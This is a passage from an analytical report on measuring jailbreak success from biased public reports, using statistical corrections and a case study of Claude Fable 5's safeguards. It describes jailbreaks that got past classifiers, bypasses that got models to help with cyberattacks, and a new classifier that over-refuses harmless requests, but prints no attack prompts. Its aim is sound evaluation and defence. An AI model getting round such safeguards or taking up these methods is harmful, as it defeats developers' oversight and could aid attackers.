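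Averaging the success rates that attackers and developers report does not generally cancel their opposite biases. Suppose attackers are five times as likely to publish a success as a failure, and developers are five times as likely to publish a failed attack as a successful one. The attackers' bias multiplies the reported odds of success by five, and the developers' bias divides them by five.

| True success rate | Attack papers | Developer reports | Plain average |
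|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 56% | 5% | 30% |
| 50% | 83% | 17% | 50% |
| 80% | 95% | 44% | 70% |

Even though the biases are exact opposites, the plain average is correct only when the true rate is 50%. Averaging on the logit scale corrects this. With a true rate of 20%, the reported odds are 1.25 from attackers and 0.05 from developers, and √(1.25 × 0.05) = 0.25, which converts back to 20%. But if developers were only twice as likely to publish a failed attack as a successful one, the same calculation would give 28%. Pooling all the published attempts would be even less accurate if attackers published far more of them. With nine attempts from attackers for every one from developers, it would give about 50%.

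The two records are more useful as limits on the true rate. An analyst who is confident about the direction of each bias can conclude from the first row that the true rate lies between 5% and 56%. As with worst-case ranges, both records must measure the same rate, so the analyst can't combine a developer's single-attempt rate with an attacker's best-of-100 rate.

For the strongest attack, both biases may run in the same direction. Attackers who profit from it want to keep it secret, and so does a developer that hasn't fixed the weakness. Both records would then understate the maximum success rate, and no average of the two could correct the error.

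### When reporters know the correction

Reporters can also adapt to a correction once they know how it works. Suppose an analyst ignores records that contain no failures, because dividing their odds has no effect, and divides the odds in all other records by ten. An attacker has succeeded in 50 of 500 attempts, so the true rate is 10%. If the attacker publishes only the successes, the analyst ignores them. If the attacker also publishes five of the 450 failures, all truthfully reported, the reported rate is 50 out of 55, or 91%, and the corrected rate is 50%. The analyst should have divided by 90, because the attacker published every success but only one in 90 failures, but the analyst can't learn that from the record.

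Token failures can also defeat a correction based on test size. In the earlier example with six tests and a true average of 80%, withholding all three 70% results left both the public rate and the corrected rate at 90%. If the tester then adds a test of just ten prompts, with five successes, the plain average falls. But small tests now seem to have lower rates than large ones, so the regression on 1/√n raises the corrected rate to about 101%.

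Reporters who know the threshold in a step selection model can similarly publish a few results just below it to hide the drop in publication probability.

Economic theory suggests that even a biased reporter will disclose some failures. *Strategic Argumentation* analyses an expert who chooses which arguments to show a decision maker, who can verify each argument but not how many the expert has. A biased expert exaggerates but still reveals some unfavourable arguments, and exaggerates more if the decision maker expects honesty. A few published failures are therefore weak evidence that the record is complete, and giving extra credit for them would encourage reporters to publish just enough to earn it.

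If buyers start to distrust system cards that lack a success rate for 100 attempts, a developer can adapt without hiding anything by running that test with a weak attack and publishing the low rate. Nasr and colleagues used stronger attacks to overturn near-zero success rates. Those rates could have come from honest tests, but a developer who wanted a low number could deliberately choose the same kind of weak test.

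Existing jailbreak reports probably contain little of this behaviour, because nobody yet seems to apply publication-bias corrections to them. Reporters would have more reason to adapt if buyers, regulators or bounty programmes began to rely on corrected rates.

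## Pseudonymous reports: unknown attempts, copies and false claims

Companies and academics may hide results, but readers know who they are and can ask them questions. Many jailbreaks, however, come from people whose real names the public doesn't know. A *pseudonymous report* is a public claim made under a lasting name that isn't tied to a known person or institution. Pliny the Liberator is one of the best-known pseudonyms in this field. When Latent Space interviewed Pliny and a colleague called John V for the podcast episode *Jailbreaking AGI*, it altered their voices to protect them.

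In February 2026, 0DIN (2026), a bounty programme for AI weaknesses, published a jailbreak affecting eight models and credited it to "Anonymous". Readers can't tell whether the same person found any of the programme's other jailbreaks, so they have to judge this one by how much they trust 0DIN. Pliny, by contrast, uses one pseudonym, so readers can compare the latest claim with earlier ones. Someone using a pseudonym can therefore build a reputation, which a false claim could damage.

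### What a post leaves out

Meta-analysts normally assume that each study counts its attempts, tests one known model version, appears only once, is independent of the others and describes something that really happened. A pseudonymous post may meet none of these conditions.

Even a failed search is informative if the number of attempts is known, but many posts don't give it. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, reports that by January 2026 testers had made 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's safeguards over more than 1,700 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. If the attempts were independent, the chance that any single attempt would find one would be below about 3/198,000, or 1.5 in 100,000, with 95% confidence. This limit is rough because testers learn from their failures, but someone who posts "I tried for a week and got nowhere" doesn't give enough information to calculate any limit.

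It can also be unclear which model an attacker broke. SecurityWeek reported that, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Pliny claimed to have bypassed its safety layer. But Fable 5 automatically passes requests in sensitive areas of cybersecurity and biology to an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. A screenshot of a harmful answer in one of these areas could therefore show the older model's output.

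### Forty posts about four techniques

People copy, translate and reword jailbreak posts, and the copies add little information. Statisticians measure this loss with the *design effect*. If posts come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group, the variance of the average is

1 + (m − 1)ρ

times what it would be if all the posts were independent. Dividing the number of posts by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

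Suppose forty posts report success rates for only four techniques, with ten posts per technique. If the posts on each technique are copies that report the same rate, the correlation within techniques (ρ) is 1 and the design effect is 10, so the forty posts give only as much information as four independent ones. If success rates differ between techniques with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average has a standard error of 10 points, but an analyst who treated the posts as independent would calculate 3.2 points. Posters who reran the technique on their own prompts would add some information. With ρ = 0.5, for example, the effective sample size is about seven.

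The formula assumes groups of equal size, but some jailbreaks go viral. If one technique accounts for 31 of the 40 posts and the other three have three posts each, a plain average mostly reflects the viral technique and has an effective sample size of only 1.6. Averaging within each technique first brings the effective sample size back to four.

A large collection by one author has the same problem. Failure First extracted 149 jailbreak prompts for 40 platforms from Pliny's public library. Even if ρ were only 0.1, the design effect would be 15.8, and the 149 prompts would count as about nine independent ones in an estimate for jailbreak prompts in general.

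It isn't always clear what counts as a separate technique. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) mention research that combined simple public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. Ten techniques, for example, can form 45 pairs and 120 triples. An analyst could count these as 165 jailbreaks, ten techniques, or a single weakness if one fix would stop them all.

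### Accounts and people

An analyst who knows which posts belong together can correct for copying. Pseudonyms make this difficult because they hide which accounts belong to the same person. Suppose four people each control five accounts, and each account posts twice, giving 40 posts in total. If each person keeps posting the same result, grouping by account gives an effective sample size of 20 instead of four, which makes the standard error too small by a factor of 2.2.

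Several people can also share a pseudonym. According to Latent Space, Pliny leads BT6, a collective of 28 hackers. The others may not post as Pliny, but readers would have trouble telling if they did. Grouping reports by name would then treat independent findings as copies and make the margin of error too wide, which is safer than making it too narrow. The name's reputation would also be less reliable, because the person making the latest claim might not be the one who earned it.

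Comparing the prompts themselves can reveal copies no matter who posted them, though only if the posters publish their prompts.

### How much a post is worth

Some posts describe jailbreaks that don't work. The author may be lying, or may have mistaken a useless answer for a dangerous one, as automated judges often do. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a claim is true depends on how many attackers have a working jailbreak, how often those attackers post, and how often the others post a false claim.

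Suppose 1,000 people attack a model. A hundred of them find a working jailbreak, and half of those post about it. Of the 900 who fail, 5% claim to have succeeded. The public sees 50 true claims and 45 false ones, so the probability that a given claim is true is

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 53%.

Although 95% of the unsuccessful attackers made no false claim, a post is only slightly more likely to be true than false. The result depends heavily on how hard the model is to break:

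| Attackers with a working jailbreak | True claims if 1% of the others post falsely | True claims if 5% do |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 53% |
| 1% | 34% | 9% |

False claims therefore do the most damage to the public record on the best-defended models, where there are few true claims to outnumber them.

An independent second report makes it much more likely that a jailbreak works. In the example with 1,000 attackers, people with a working jailbreak are ten times as likely to post as people without one, so the first post raises the odds that the jailbreak works from 1:9 to 10:9. If a second person tests the same jailbreak independently and is equally reliable, their post raises the odds to 100:9, a probability of 92%. If the second person just repeats the first post, the odds stay at 10:9.

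A good reputation also makes a claim more credible, but building that reputation takes many confirmed claims. If a random sample of 20 claims under one name are all true, up to 14% of that person's claims could still be false (at 95% confidence). The sample is unlikely to be random, because outsiders can check published jailbreaks but not withheld ones. A record of jailbreaking older, weaker models may also be a poor guide to claims about newer ones.

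### The announcement of 24 July 2026

A news aggregator reported that Pliny announced a universal jailbreak on 24 July 2026 and withheld it pending disclosure. Withholding a dangerous jailbreak until developers can fix it is responsible, but it means outsiders cannot test the claim.

Nobody seems to have publicly confirmed or refuted the claim since. On 3 August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that the most recent universal jailbreak had got OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. They don't name the person who found it, so it may not be Pliny's, and an analyst shouldn't count it as confirmation.

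A lack of confirmation is only weak evidence that a claim is false. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer any concrete way to report jailbreaks, and that developers grade the reports themselves and have a reason to play down their severity. When Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI in October 2025, the only response was automatic. If developers publicly confirmed one in ten true claims and no false ones, silence would lower the 53% probability in the earlier example only to 50%. A later failure to reproduce the jailbreak would also be hard to interpret, since the developer might have fixed the weakness by then.

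A meta-analyst should leave the success rate for this announcement blank. Recording it as one success in one attempt gives a success rate of 100% and a standard error of zero. The common remedy of adding half a success and half a failure gives 75%, with a 95% interval from 11 to 99%. Both methods would give the same figures for any other announcement of a working jailbreak, and Pliny may have made many more attempts than one. Even if Pliny had stated a success rate, no outsider could check it.

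The date is more useful because, if the claim is true, someone had broken the model by 24 July, which sets an upper limit on how long the first universal jailbreak took to find. A study of the time from a model's release to its first jailbreak could use that limit. An analyst could also include the announcement as a possible existence proof, estimate the probability that it is true, and show how the conclusion changes without it.

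Leaving out every unverified claim would cause a different bias. Responsible attackers withhold the most dangerous jailbreaks, so a dataset of published prompts would overrepresent the less serious ones.

### Overlap between two lists

Reports without success rates may still help estimate how many kinds of weakness nobody has reported. Ecologists use *capture-recapture* for a similar problem. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and later count the marked animals in a second catch.

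Suppose one reporter lists 30 weaknesses in a model, another lists 20, and ten appear on both lists. The first reporter found half of the weaknesses on the second list. If the lists are independent, that reporter probably found about half of all the weaknesses, so there are about 60. This is the *Lincoln-Petersen estimate*,

first list × second list / overlap = 30 × 20 / 10 = 60.

The two lists contain 40 different weaknesses, which leaves about 20 that neither reporter found.

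If the second reporter copied from the first and the overlap rose to 18, the estimate would be 30 × 20 / 18 ≈ 33. The lists would contain 32 different weaknesses, so it would look as if only one remained. The margin of error would also shrink, making the wrong estimate look much more precise. Chapman's version of the formula, which corrects for small counts, gives 58 ± 19 for the independent lists and 33 ± 3 after copying.

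Competition between reporters can have the opposite effect. A bounty that pays only the first person to find a weakness gives others a reason to avoid known ones. If the overlap fell to two, the estimate would rise to 300.

*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) used capture-recapture to estimate how many of an AI agent's actions were missing from all of three incomplete logs, and compared the estimates with the known true number. When exact identifiers were used to match the records, about 95% of the 95% intervals contained the true number. After Theodoro duplicated 5% of the lines in all three logs, only 9% did, and with 5% forged lines none did. Matching records by what the action did, instead of by identifier, reduced the share of intervals containing the true number to 40% in one of the two test environments. An analyst of jailbreak reports has no exact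 identifiers and would have to decide which prompts describe the same weakness.

Missing records also caused errors when some kinds of action were more likely to be lost than others. When Theodoro raised the loss rate by a fifth for actions that one of the logs couldn't record, only 19% of the intervals contained the true number, and the intervals were barely wider than before. Dangerous jailbreaks could cause a similar error, since every reporter has reasons to keep them private.

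Capture-recapture did better in a test where the logging software actually failed and restarted. The interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 usable runs, or in 269 of 300 if the 23 runs that Theodoro set aside count as misses. This result required a record of the system's final state as well as two ordinary logs. With the ordinary logs alone, the interval contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs. Public jailbreak reporters read and copy each other's posts, so an analyst would want at least one source independent of them, such as a developer's own test records.

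### Findings seen only once

*Good-Turing estimation* needs only one collection of reports. If s kinds of weakness appear exactly once among n reports, the chance that the next report describes a new kind is about

s / n.

To see why, pick one of the reports at random and check whether any other report is of the same kind. No other report is if that kind appears only once, which is true of s of the n reports. For example, if ten independent reports describe one weakness three times and seven other weaknesses once each, the chance that the next report describes a new weakness is about 70%.

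The method is already used in software testing. A *fuzzer* is a program that feeds other software huge numbers of generated inputs to look for faults. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, treated each input as an animal and each behaviour of the tested program as a species. Over a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing on six open-source programs, the estimates had fairly little bias and improved as the number of inputs grew. This was encouraging because the fuzzer used earlier results to choose new inputs, so the inputs were not independent.

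Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, apply the same formula to reports from people testing software before release. They simulated 25 bug encounters in a program with 20 equally common bugs. The estimated chance of meeting an unseen bug averaged 29.3%, against a true average of 27.7%. The estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 53% of the simulations, so the formula gives an upper bound only on average.

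Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas also warn that the reports must be genuine encounters, not a curated list with one entry per bug. Because each bug appears only once on such a list, s/n is 100% no matter how complete the list is. A library of 149 distinct jailbreak prompts would give this result. Copying causes the opposite error. If someone reposts each of the ten reports in the earlier example once, no weakness appears exactly once, and the estimate falls from 70% to zero.

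The meaning of n also differs between software testing and jailbreak posts. A fuzzer can count every input, including those that reveal nothing, so s/n is the chance that the next input reveals something new. With public posts, n counts only the posts, so s/n is at best the chance that the next post reveals something new. A red team that logged all its attempts could estimate the chance for its next attempt, if it kept testing in the same way.

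Capture-recapture and Good-Turing estimation count kinds of weakness, so neither gives an attack success rate. The same is true of a catalogue like 0DIN's, which lists eleven jailbreaks that work on Claude Fable 5. The count would be eleven whether each jailbreak worked once in 10,000 attempts or every time. If a model has a single weakness that everyone knows about and can exploit on every attempt, Good-Turing estimation gives a zero chance of finding a new one, while the attack success rate is 100%.

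## Claude Fable 5: many reports about one model

The public reports about one model show how well these methods work in practice. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the general version of Claude Mythos 5, whose hacking skills it considered too dangerous to offer to everyone. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 also has *classifiers*, separate AI systems that detect sensitive requests, which are then sent to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. Three days later the US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic withdrew both models until the end of the month. By 16 June, five tests of Fable 5's safeguards were publicly known, each reported by a different party.

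### Five reports in eight days

In its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that an external bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the public part of the bounty, run with Gray Swan, had drawn about 100,000 attempts by 5 June, which Anthropic estimated at around 1,000 hours of work. Participants found two jailbreaks that each worked on a single task, but they were attacking Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, not Fable 5. A private bounty did target Fable 5, and none of its 2,000 submissions succeeded. Anthropic acknowledges that participants couldn't run highly automated attacks or rewind a conversation after a block. The public attempts also averaged one every 36 seconds, so most were probably brief.

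Britain's AISI tested Fable 5's final safeguards and got further. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that worked on single questions about cyberattacks. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model through several steps of a malicious task but couldn't reliably complete long ones. Anthropic published these findings in the system card with AISI's warning that the time taken is not a measure of relative robustness, because the testing window was short and AISI had to adapt its methods. AISI has no product to sell, though it depends on developers for early access.

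Pliny's claim came shortly after the release. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Anthropic replied that Fable 5 hadn't written some of these answers and that the others contained only general, publicly available information. It also argued that Pliny had overcome the model's own refusals but not the classifiers. A quick success helps Pliny's reputation and harms Anthropic's, and no neutral judge seems to have examined the full answers.

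Amazon's researchers found another way past the safeguards and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else, and then told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the model had identified a number of software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon won't discuss its conversations with the government, so what the public knows about Amazon's report comes largely from Anthropic and an expert Anthropic showed it to. Amazon's motives are unclear. It has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, which is a reason to keep quiet, but it also sells cloud services to customers who worry about cyberattacks.

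On 16 June, 0DIN reported that 11 jailbreaks from its existing catalogue worked on Fable 5 on the first day, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. It didn't give the size of the catalogue, and it called 11 a minimum because its testing ended early when Anthropic withdrew the model. 0DIN sells a scanner that runs this kind of test, so it benefits from showing that even a well-defended model has weaknesses.

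| Reporter | Interest | Successes | Denominator | Judge | Closest target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (public bounty) | Reassuring customers and officials | 2 narrow, 0 universal | About 100,000 attempts, on Opus 4.8 | Not named | One-shot rate |
| AISI | Public safety | 1 jailbreak, later extended | A few hours, then about two days | AISI | Time to a jailbreak |
| Pliny | Reputation | Several answers, disputed | Unknown | Pliny; Anthropic disagrees | Existence proof |
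| Amazon | Mixed | 1 method, several vulnerabilities | Not public | Amazon; Anthropic disagrees | Existence proof |
| 0DIN | Selling security tests | 11 jailbreaks | Catalogue of unknown size | 0DIN | Share of known attacks that still work |

### Which report led to the export controls?

Accounts differ on what prompted the order. 0DIN named Pliny's post as the immediate cause. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) first linked the order to AISI's jailbreak, then added that the Wall Street Journal had traced the order to Amazon. The evidence for Amazon is the strongest. Herrera and Nolan's sources describe the calls in detail, and Anthropic later wrote that the order came after the government learned of Amazon's report. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* also quotes the administration's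 version, in which a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government came forward, a description that fits Amazon far better than a pseudonymous hacker.

Even so, Amazon's report may have been the trigger for the order rather than the main reason for it. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. An analyst therefore shouldn't treat the government's reaction as independent evidence that the jailbreak was severe.

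It is also unclear how many jailbreaks officials heard about. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called the administration. Two weeks later, CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) cited reports that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken the model. But the other companies may have been calling about Amazon's finding. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company understood that the government had received one potential jailbreak. A meta-analyst could count this episode as one success or as six.

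Secondhand accounts can inflate the count further. Schneier (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, a short post on a popular security blog, that someone had bypassed the restriction, and he did not mention any dispute.

### Did Amazon's finding matter?

Anthropic mainly argues that the finding gave attackers nothing new. It tested other models on the same material and found that several weaker ones, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the single flaw. Anthropic considers the request a borderline case. It deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, to leave a margin for error, and says that Amazon's method got past the classifiers only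 within that margin.

Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's paper at Anthropic's invitation and came to a similar view. *‘It’s not a jailbreak’* (Ma, 2026) quotes her as saying that the researchers had used capabilities defenders need. In a longer explanation quoted in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* (Willison, 2026), she argues that removing those capabilities would make the model worse at fixing bugs.

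The administration believed that the barrier between Fable 5 and the hacking skills of Mythos 5 had failed, and that the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities. One official told Axios that they didn't regard other companies' models as national security threats, because those models fell short of Mythos's level. On this view, it matters little that GPT-5.5 can produce the same output, since bypassing its safeguards gives access only to GPT-5.5. The administration also blamed Anthropic's response. Sacks said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the company got 90 minutes' notice and no details of the threat.

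Anthropic's comparison measures what Amazon's researchers obtained, while the administration worried about what someone else could obtain with the same method. A test on easy material can't resolve that worry. If any recent model can find every flaw in a piece of code, Fable 5 and Haiku 4.5 will both find them all, and the result won't show whether the same method could get Fable 5 to find a harder flaw that Haiku would miss. Amazon's material seems to have been at least partly easy, since Moussouris says it consisted of open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which the researchers had planted flaws.

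However, the administration has published no evidence that the method reached anything more dangerous. On the public record, Anthropic has the better case about how severe the finding was, although it chose the test, the comparison models and the outside expert itself. Anthropic also reports that government researchers at CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the incident and found both extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order.

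Anthropic then trained a new classifier that, by the company's own figures, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also refuses harmless requests more often. That percentage applies only to this technique, not to how often Fable 5 resists attacks in general.

### Trying to pool the reports

A meta-analysis needs the same quantity from every report, and here only the two bounties give successes per attempt. The public bounty's rate is 2 in 100,000, or 0.002%. The private bounty's rate is zero, so weighting by precision fails. Adding half a success and half a failure to each record gives 0.0025% for the Opus 4.8 version and 0.025% for Fable 5. This adjustment makes Fable 5 look ten times as easy to break, although nobody in the private bounty broke it.

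The private bounty was too small to show whether the public one is a fair substitute. If Fable 5's true rate had been 0.1%, 50 times the rate in the public bounty, there would have been about a 14% chance that all 2,000 submissions failed. This assumes the submissions were independent. A submission also may not be the same unit as an attempt, since participants in Gray Swan's earlier contests submitted only about a quarter of their chats.

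Anthropic's automated test shows how much a success rate depends on whether it counts tasks or attempts. An AI agent had up to 400 turns on each of a set of short hacking tasks to get the target model to complete it, and could rewind after a block. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* reports a 5.4% success rate on Fable 5, which is 2,700 times the public bounty's rate. If every turn were an independent attempt with the same chance of success, 5.4% over 400 turns would imply about 0.014% per turn, only seven times the bounty's rate. Neither assumption is realistic, but most of the gap could come from counting tasks instead of attempts.

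None of the standard corrections gets much further:

- A regression on study size has only two points, and a straight line fits any two points perfectly.
- A selection model needs many results that passed the same reporting rule. Anthropic reported its bounty's failures, 0DIN says it tests every new model, and Pliny and Amazon came forward because something had worked.
- Dividing the odds by r leaves the bounty's rate unchanged, because its log already includes the failures (r = 1). It can't correct Pliny's or Amazon's results either, because the public accounts of them count no failures.
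- Worst-case bounds need the number of unreported attempts, which outsiders don't know. Some successes may also be for sale. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026) describes a forum user who asked about jailbreaks for the new models and said that cheap jailbreak prompts were on offer through Telegram.

Anthropic could come closer to a complete record because it keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to detect new jailbreaks. That traffic includes failed attempts as well as successful ones. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that a review of recent usage had found no successful circumvention that produced dangerous content. But the review would have missed any jailbreak that Anthropic's tools failed to recognise, and outsiders can't repeat it.

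Selective disclosure affects comparisons between models less, because an unknown denominator can cancel out. 0DIN reported 11 jailbreaks that worked on Fable 5 and 91 that worked on Opus 4.8. If it ran the same catalogue on both models, the success rate on Fable 5 was about 12% of the rate on Opus 4.8, whatever the catalogue's size. In Anthropic's automated test, the success rates were 5.4% on Fable 5 and 56.6% on Opus 4.8, a ratio of about 10%. Two reporters with different interests and methods therefore both found roughly a tenfold improvement. The interruption of 0DIN's test is unlikely to explain its result, because 0DIN would have had to stop after only about 12% of the catalogue for the full Fable 5 count to match Opus 4.8's 91.

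That improvement may apply mainly to old attacks. Jailbreaks enter a catalogue because they worked on some earlier model, and developers can train new safeguards against the public ones. A partner of Anthropic's tried 30 public jailbreaks on Fable 5 and got no help with any harmful single-turn request about hacking, yet AISI built a new jailbreak for such requests within hours. Both results can be correct, because the partner measured resistance to known techniques, while AISI looked for the strongest attack it could develop. 0DIN's 11 successes needn't contradict the partner's result either, because they may have involved other attacks or other subjects.

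Whether anyone found a universal jailbreak also depends on the definition. Anthropic's launch announcement defines one as anything that lets a user interact with a model as if its safeguards were absent, which AISI had not achieved. CNAS calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text works on many different requests, and treats success in long tasks separately. AISI's first jailbreak might qualify under that definition. By Anthropic's definition, there was still no universal jailbreak on 30 June, and FAR.AI's later test didn't find one either. Red Hot Cyber's *Fable 5 Hacked Again After 48 Hours* (2026) reported a new individual claim in early July, which it described as an online rumour.

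### Scoring severity instead of frequency

After the export controls ended, Anthropic proposed a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic adds up scores on four components:

- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
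- *Breadth* is the number of different targets or offensive tasks it works on.
- *Ease of weaponization* is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The total sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise but not lower. If the capability gain is zero, scoring ends at CJS-0, whatever the other components are.

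Severity depends on the one-shot attack success rate only through ease of weaponization, where a jailbreak that works on the first or second try scores higher than one that needs many retries. A jailbreak that works every time is still a CJS-0 if it reveals only what any search engine would, and 0DIN's 11 jailbreaks could include several like this. Scores also change over time. Anthropic gives the example of a model jailbroken to find Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious before then, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

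Averaging severity levels would be misleading, because Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. Suppose the factor is five. Five jailbreaks at CJS-1 average 1, while four at CJS-0 and one at CJS-4 average 0.8. But the CJS-4 jailbreak is 125 times as serious as one at CJS-1, so the set with the lower average is at least 25 times as serious in total.

The scale would have narrowed the dispute over Amazon's finding but not settled it. If Anthropic is right that weaker models can do the same, the capability gain is zero and the finding is a CJS-0. The administration would have had to show that the method gave an attacker something those models couldn't. Someone would still have to judge the evidence, and Anthropic's proposal leaves a developer free to score jailbreaks of its own model. CNAS would give that job to CAISI and the National Security Agency, which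 would reproduce each reported jailbreak and test it on other companies' models. One of CNAS's own four criteria is *depth*, whether a jailbreak works only on single questions or also in long tasks. That criterion would capture the progress AISI made over its two extra days.

Anthropic called the scale an early draft and asked for comments. It also opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. A preliminary search found no final version of the scale and no published count of submissions to the programme. If Anthropic publishes only the jailbreaks it accepts, readers will get another list of successes without a denominator. Publishing the number of submissions and the reasons for rejections would help, but would still leave out failed attempts that nobody submitted.

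The definition of a success has also changed since then. Anthropic says the successor model, Fable 5.1, allows some searching for software vulnerabilities that Fable 5 was meant to block. Some of what Amazon reported in June might therefore no longer count as a jailbreak, and a lower success rate on Fable 5.1 could reflect a shorter list of forbidden requests rather than stronger safeguards.

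## Test designs that record the failures

Most of the early reports about Claude Fable 5 left out numbers that no correction could supply. Testers can collect a complete record instead by deciding in advance what they will count, logging every attempt and publishing the totals whatever the results. Gray Swan's contests came close to this, and other test designs can do the same.

### A bounty that logged every query

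*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an early bounty of this kind. Anthropic had built filters to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that got the model to answer ten set questions about weapons of mass destruction. It invited 405 people. About 183 took part and submitted 113 reports. The researchers set aside 28 reports as inapplicable, off topic or superseded. None of the other 85 showed the model answering all ten questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

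Readers can't interpret that result without knowing how much effort the testers made. The testers used Anthropic's service, so its logs contained every query, including those from people who never submitted a report. The logs recorded when testers sent each query but not how long they spent thinking about it. The researchers divided time into equal intervals and counted a tester as active in any interval with at least one query. With ten-minute intervals, for example, queries at 10:02, 10:04 and 10:31 would count as 20 minutes of work. They then asked testers how many hours they had worked, and chose the interval length that brought the estimate for the 69 who answered closest to the total they reported. Using that interval length for all testers gave an estimate of 4,720 hours.

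To check the estimate, Sharma and colleagues repeatedly fitted the interval length to 45 of the 69 answers and predicted the total for the other 24. The usual margin of error was much too narrow. To contain the reported total 90% of the time, they had to use nearly the whole range of their simulated estimates, which gave an interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours. Leaving out queries sent too fast for a person to have typed changed the average by less than 150 hours. The check compares self-reported hours with other self-reported hours, so it can't detect exaggeration that all the testers share. They acknowledge that their estimate may be too high for this reason.

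If every hour had the same chance of producing a universal jailbreak, finding none in 4,720 hours would put the rate below about one per 1,600 hours, with 95% confidence. At the lower end of the interval, the upper limit on the rate would be one per 1,100 hours.

Even the count of zero depended on a judgement. One report seemed to succeed because a mistake in the deployed system let up to 128 tokens (short pieces of text) through after the filter had flagged an answer. The researchers blamed the mistake rather than the filters and didn't count the report. That is reasonable for a test of the filters, but the answer would have been just as useful to a real attacker.

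The reports were also unrepresentative of the attempts in the log. When the researchers reran a random 10% of all queries, about 0.5% succeeded against the filtered model. In the 85 reports, the hardest question had four successful answers (5%) and the easiest had more than 30 (at least 35%). Someone who saw only the reports would overestimate the success rate of a single query at least tenfold. The same queries succeeded only about 16% of the time against a model with no safeguards, because many testers had changed the meaning of a question to get it past the filters.

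Paid testers may also differ from real attackers. Anthropic used an AI model to score most applicants on effort, skill and ethics, and admitted the highest scorers. Screening for ethics excludes the people the filters are meant to stop, though it is sensible when recruiting people to attack a model. Testers also earned full payment for an answer with half the detail of an unrestricted one, so they had no financial reason to seek more detail.

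### Tests that publish every result

A bounty covers one system for a limited time, while Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is a standing public record. The company writes its own tests, runs them on new models and says it publishes every result. In early December 2026, the tracker had 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. On its test of requests about chemical weapons, a single attempt had a 1.4% chance of success against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

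This prevents a developer from withholding a bad score, but not every model has taken every test. The chemical test covers 54 models, and GPT-6.2 Astra has 16 results while Gemini 4 Neon has eight. Readers can see these gaps but can't tell why a model hasn't taken a particular test.

The tracker also reports Gray Swan's contests. In one held from 16 to 27 November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 157,308 (2.8%) succeeded. Only 1,179 people broke any model, so a list of successes would have left out 74% of the participants. The 2.8% rate is per message, whereas the rates of 3.2% and 3.5% from Gray Swan's earlier contests were per chat. A chat can contain many messages, so the lower rate doesn't show that models became more resistant.

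Gray Swan keeps its benchmark questions private so that developers can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking them. Chouldechova and colleagues were able to read another team's list of harmful requests, and found that some were harmless. A tester could allow the same check by publishing each set of questions after replacing it.

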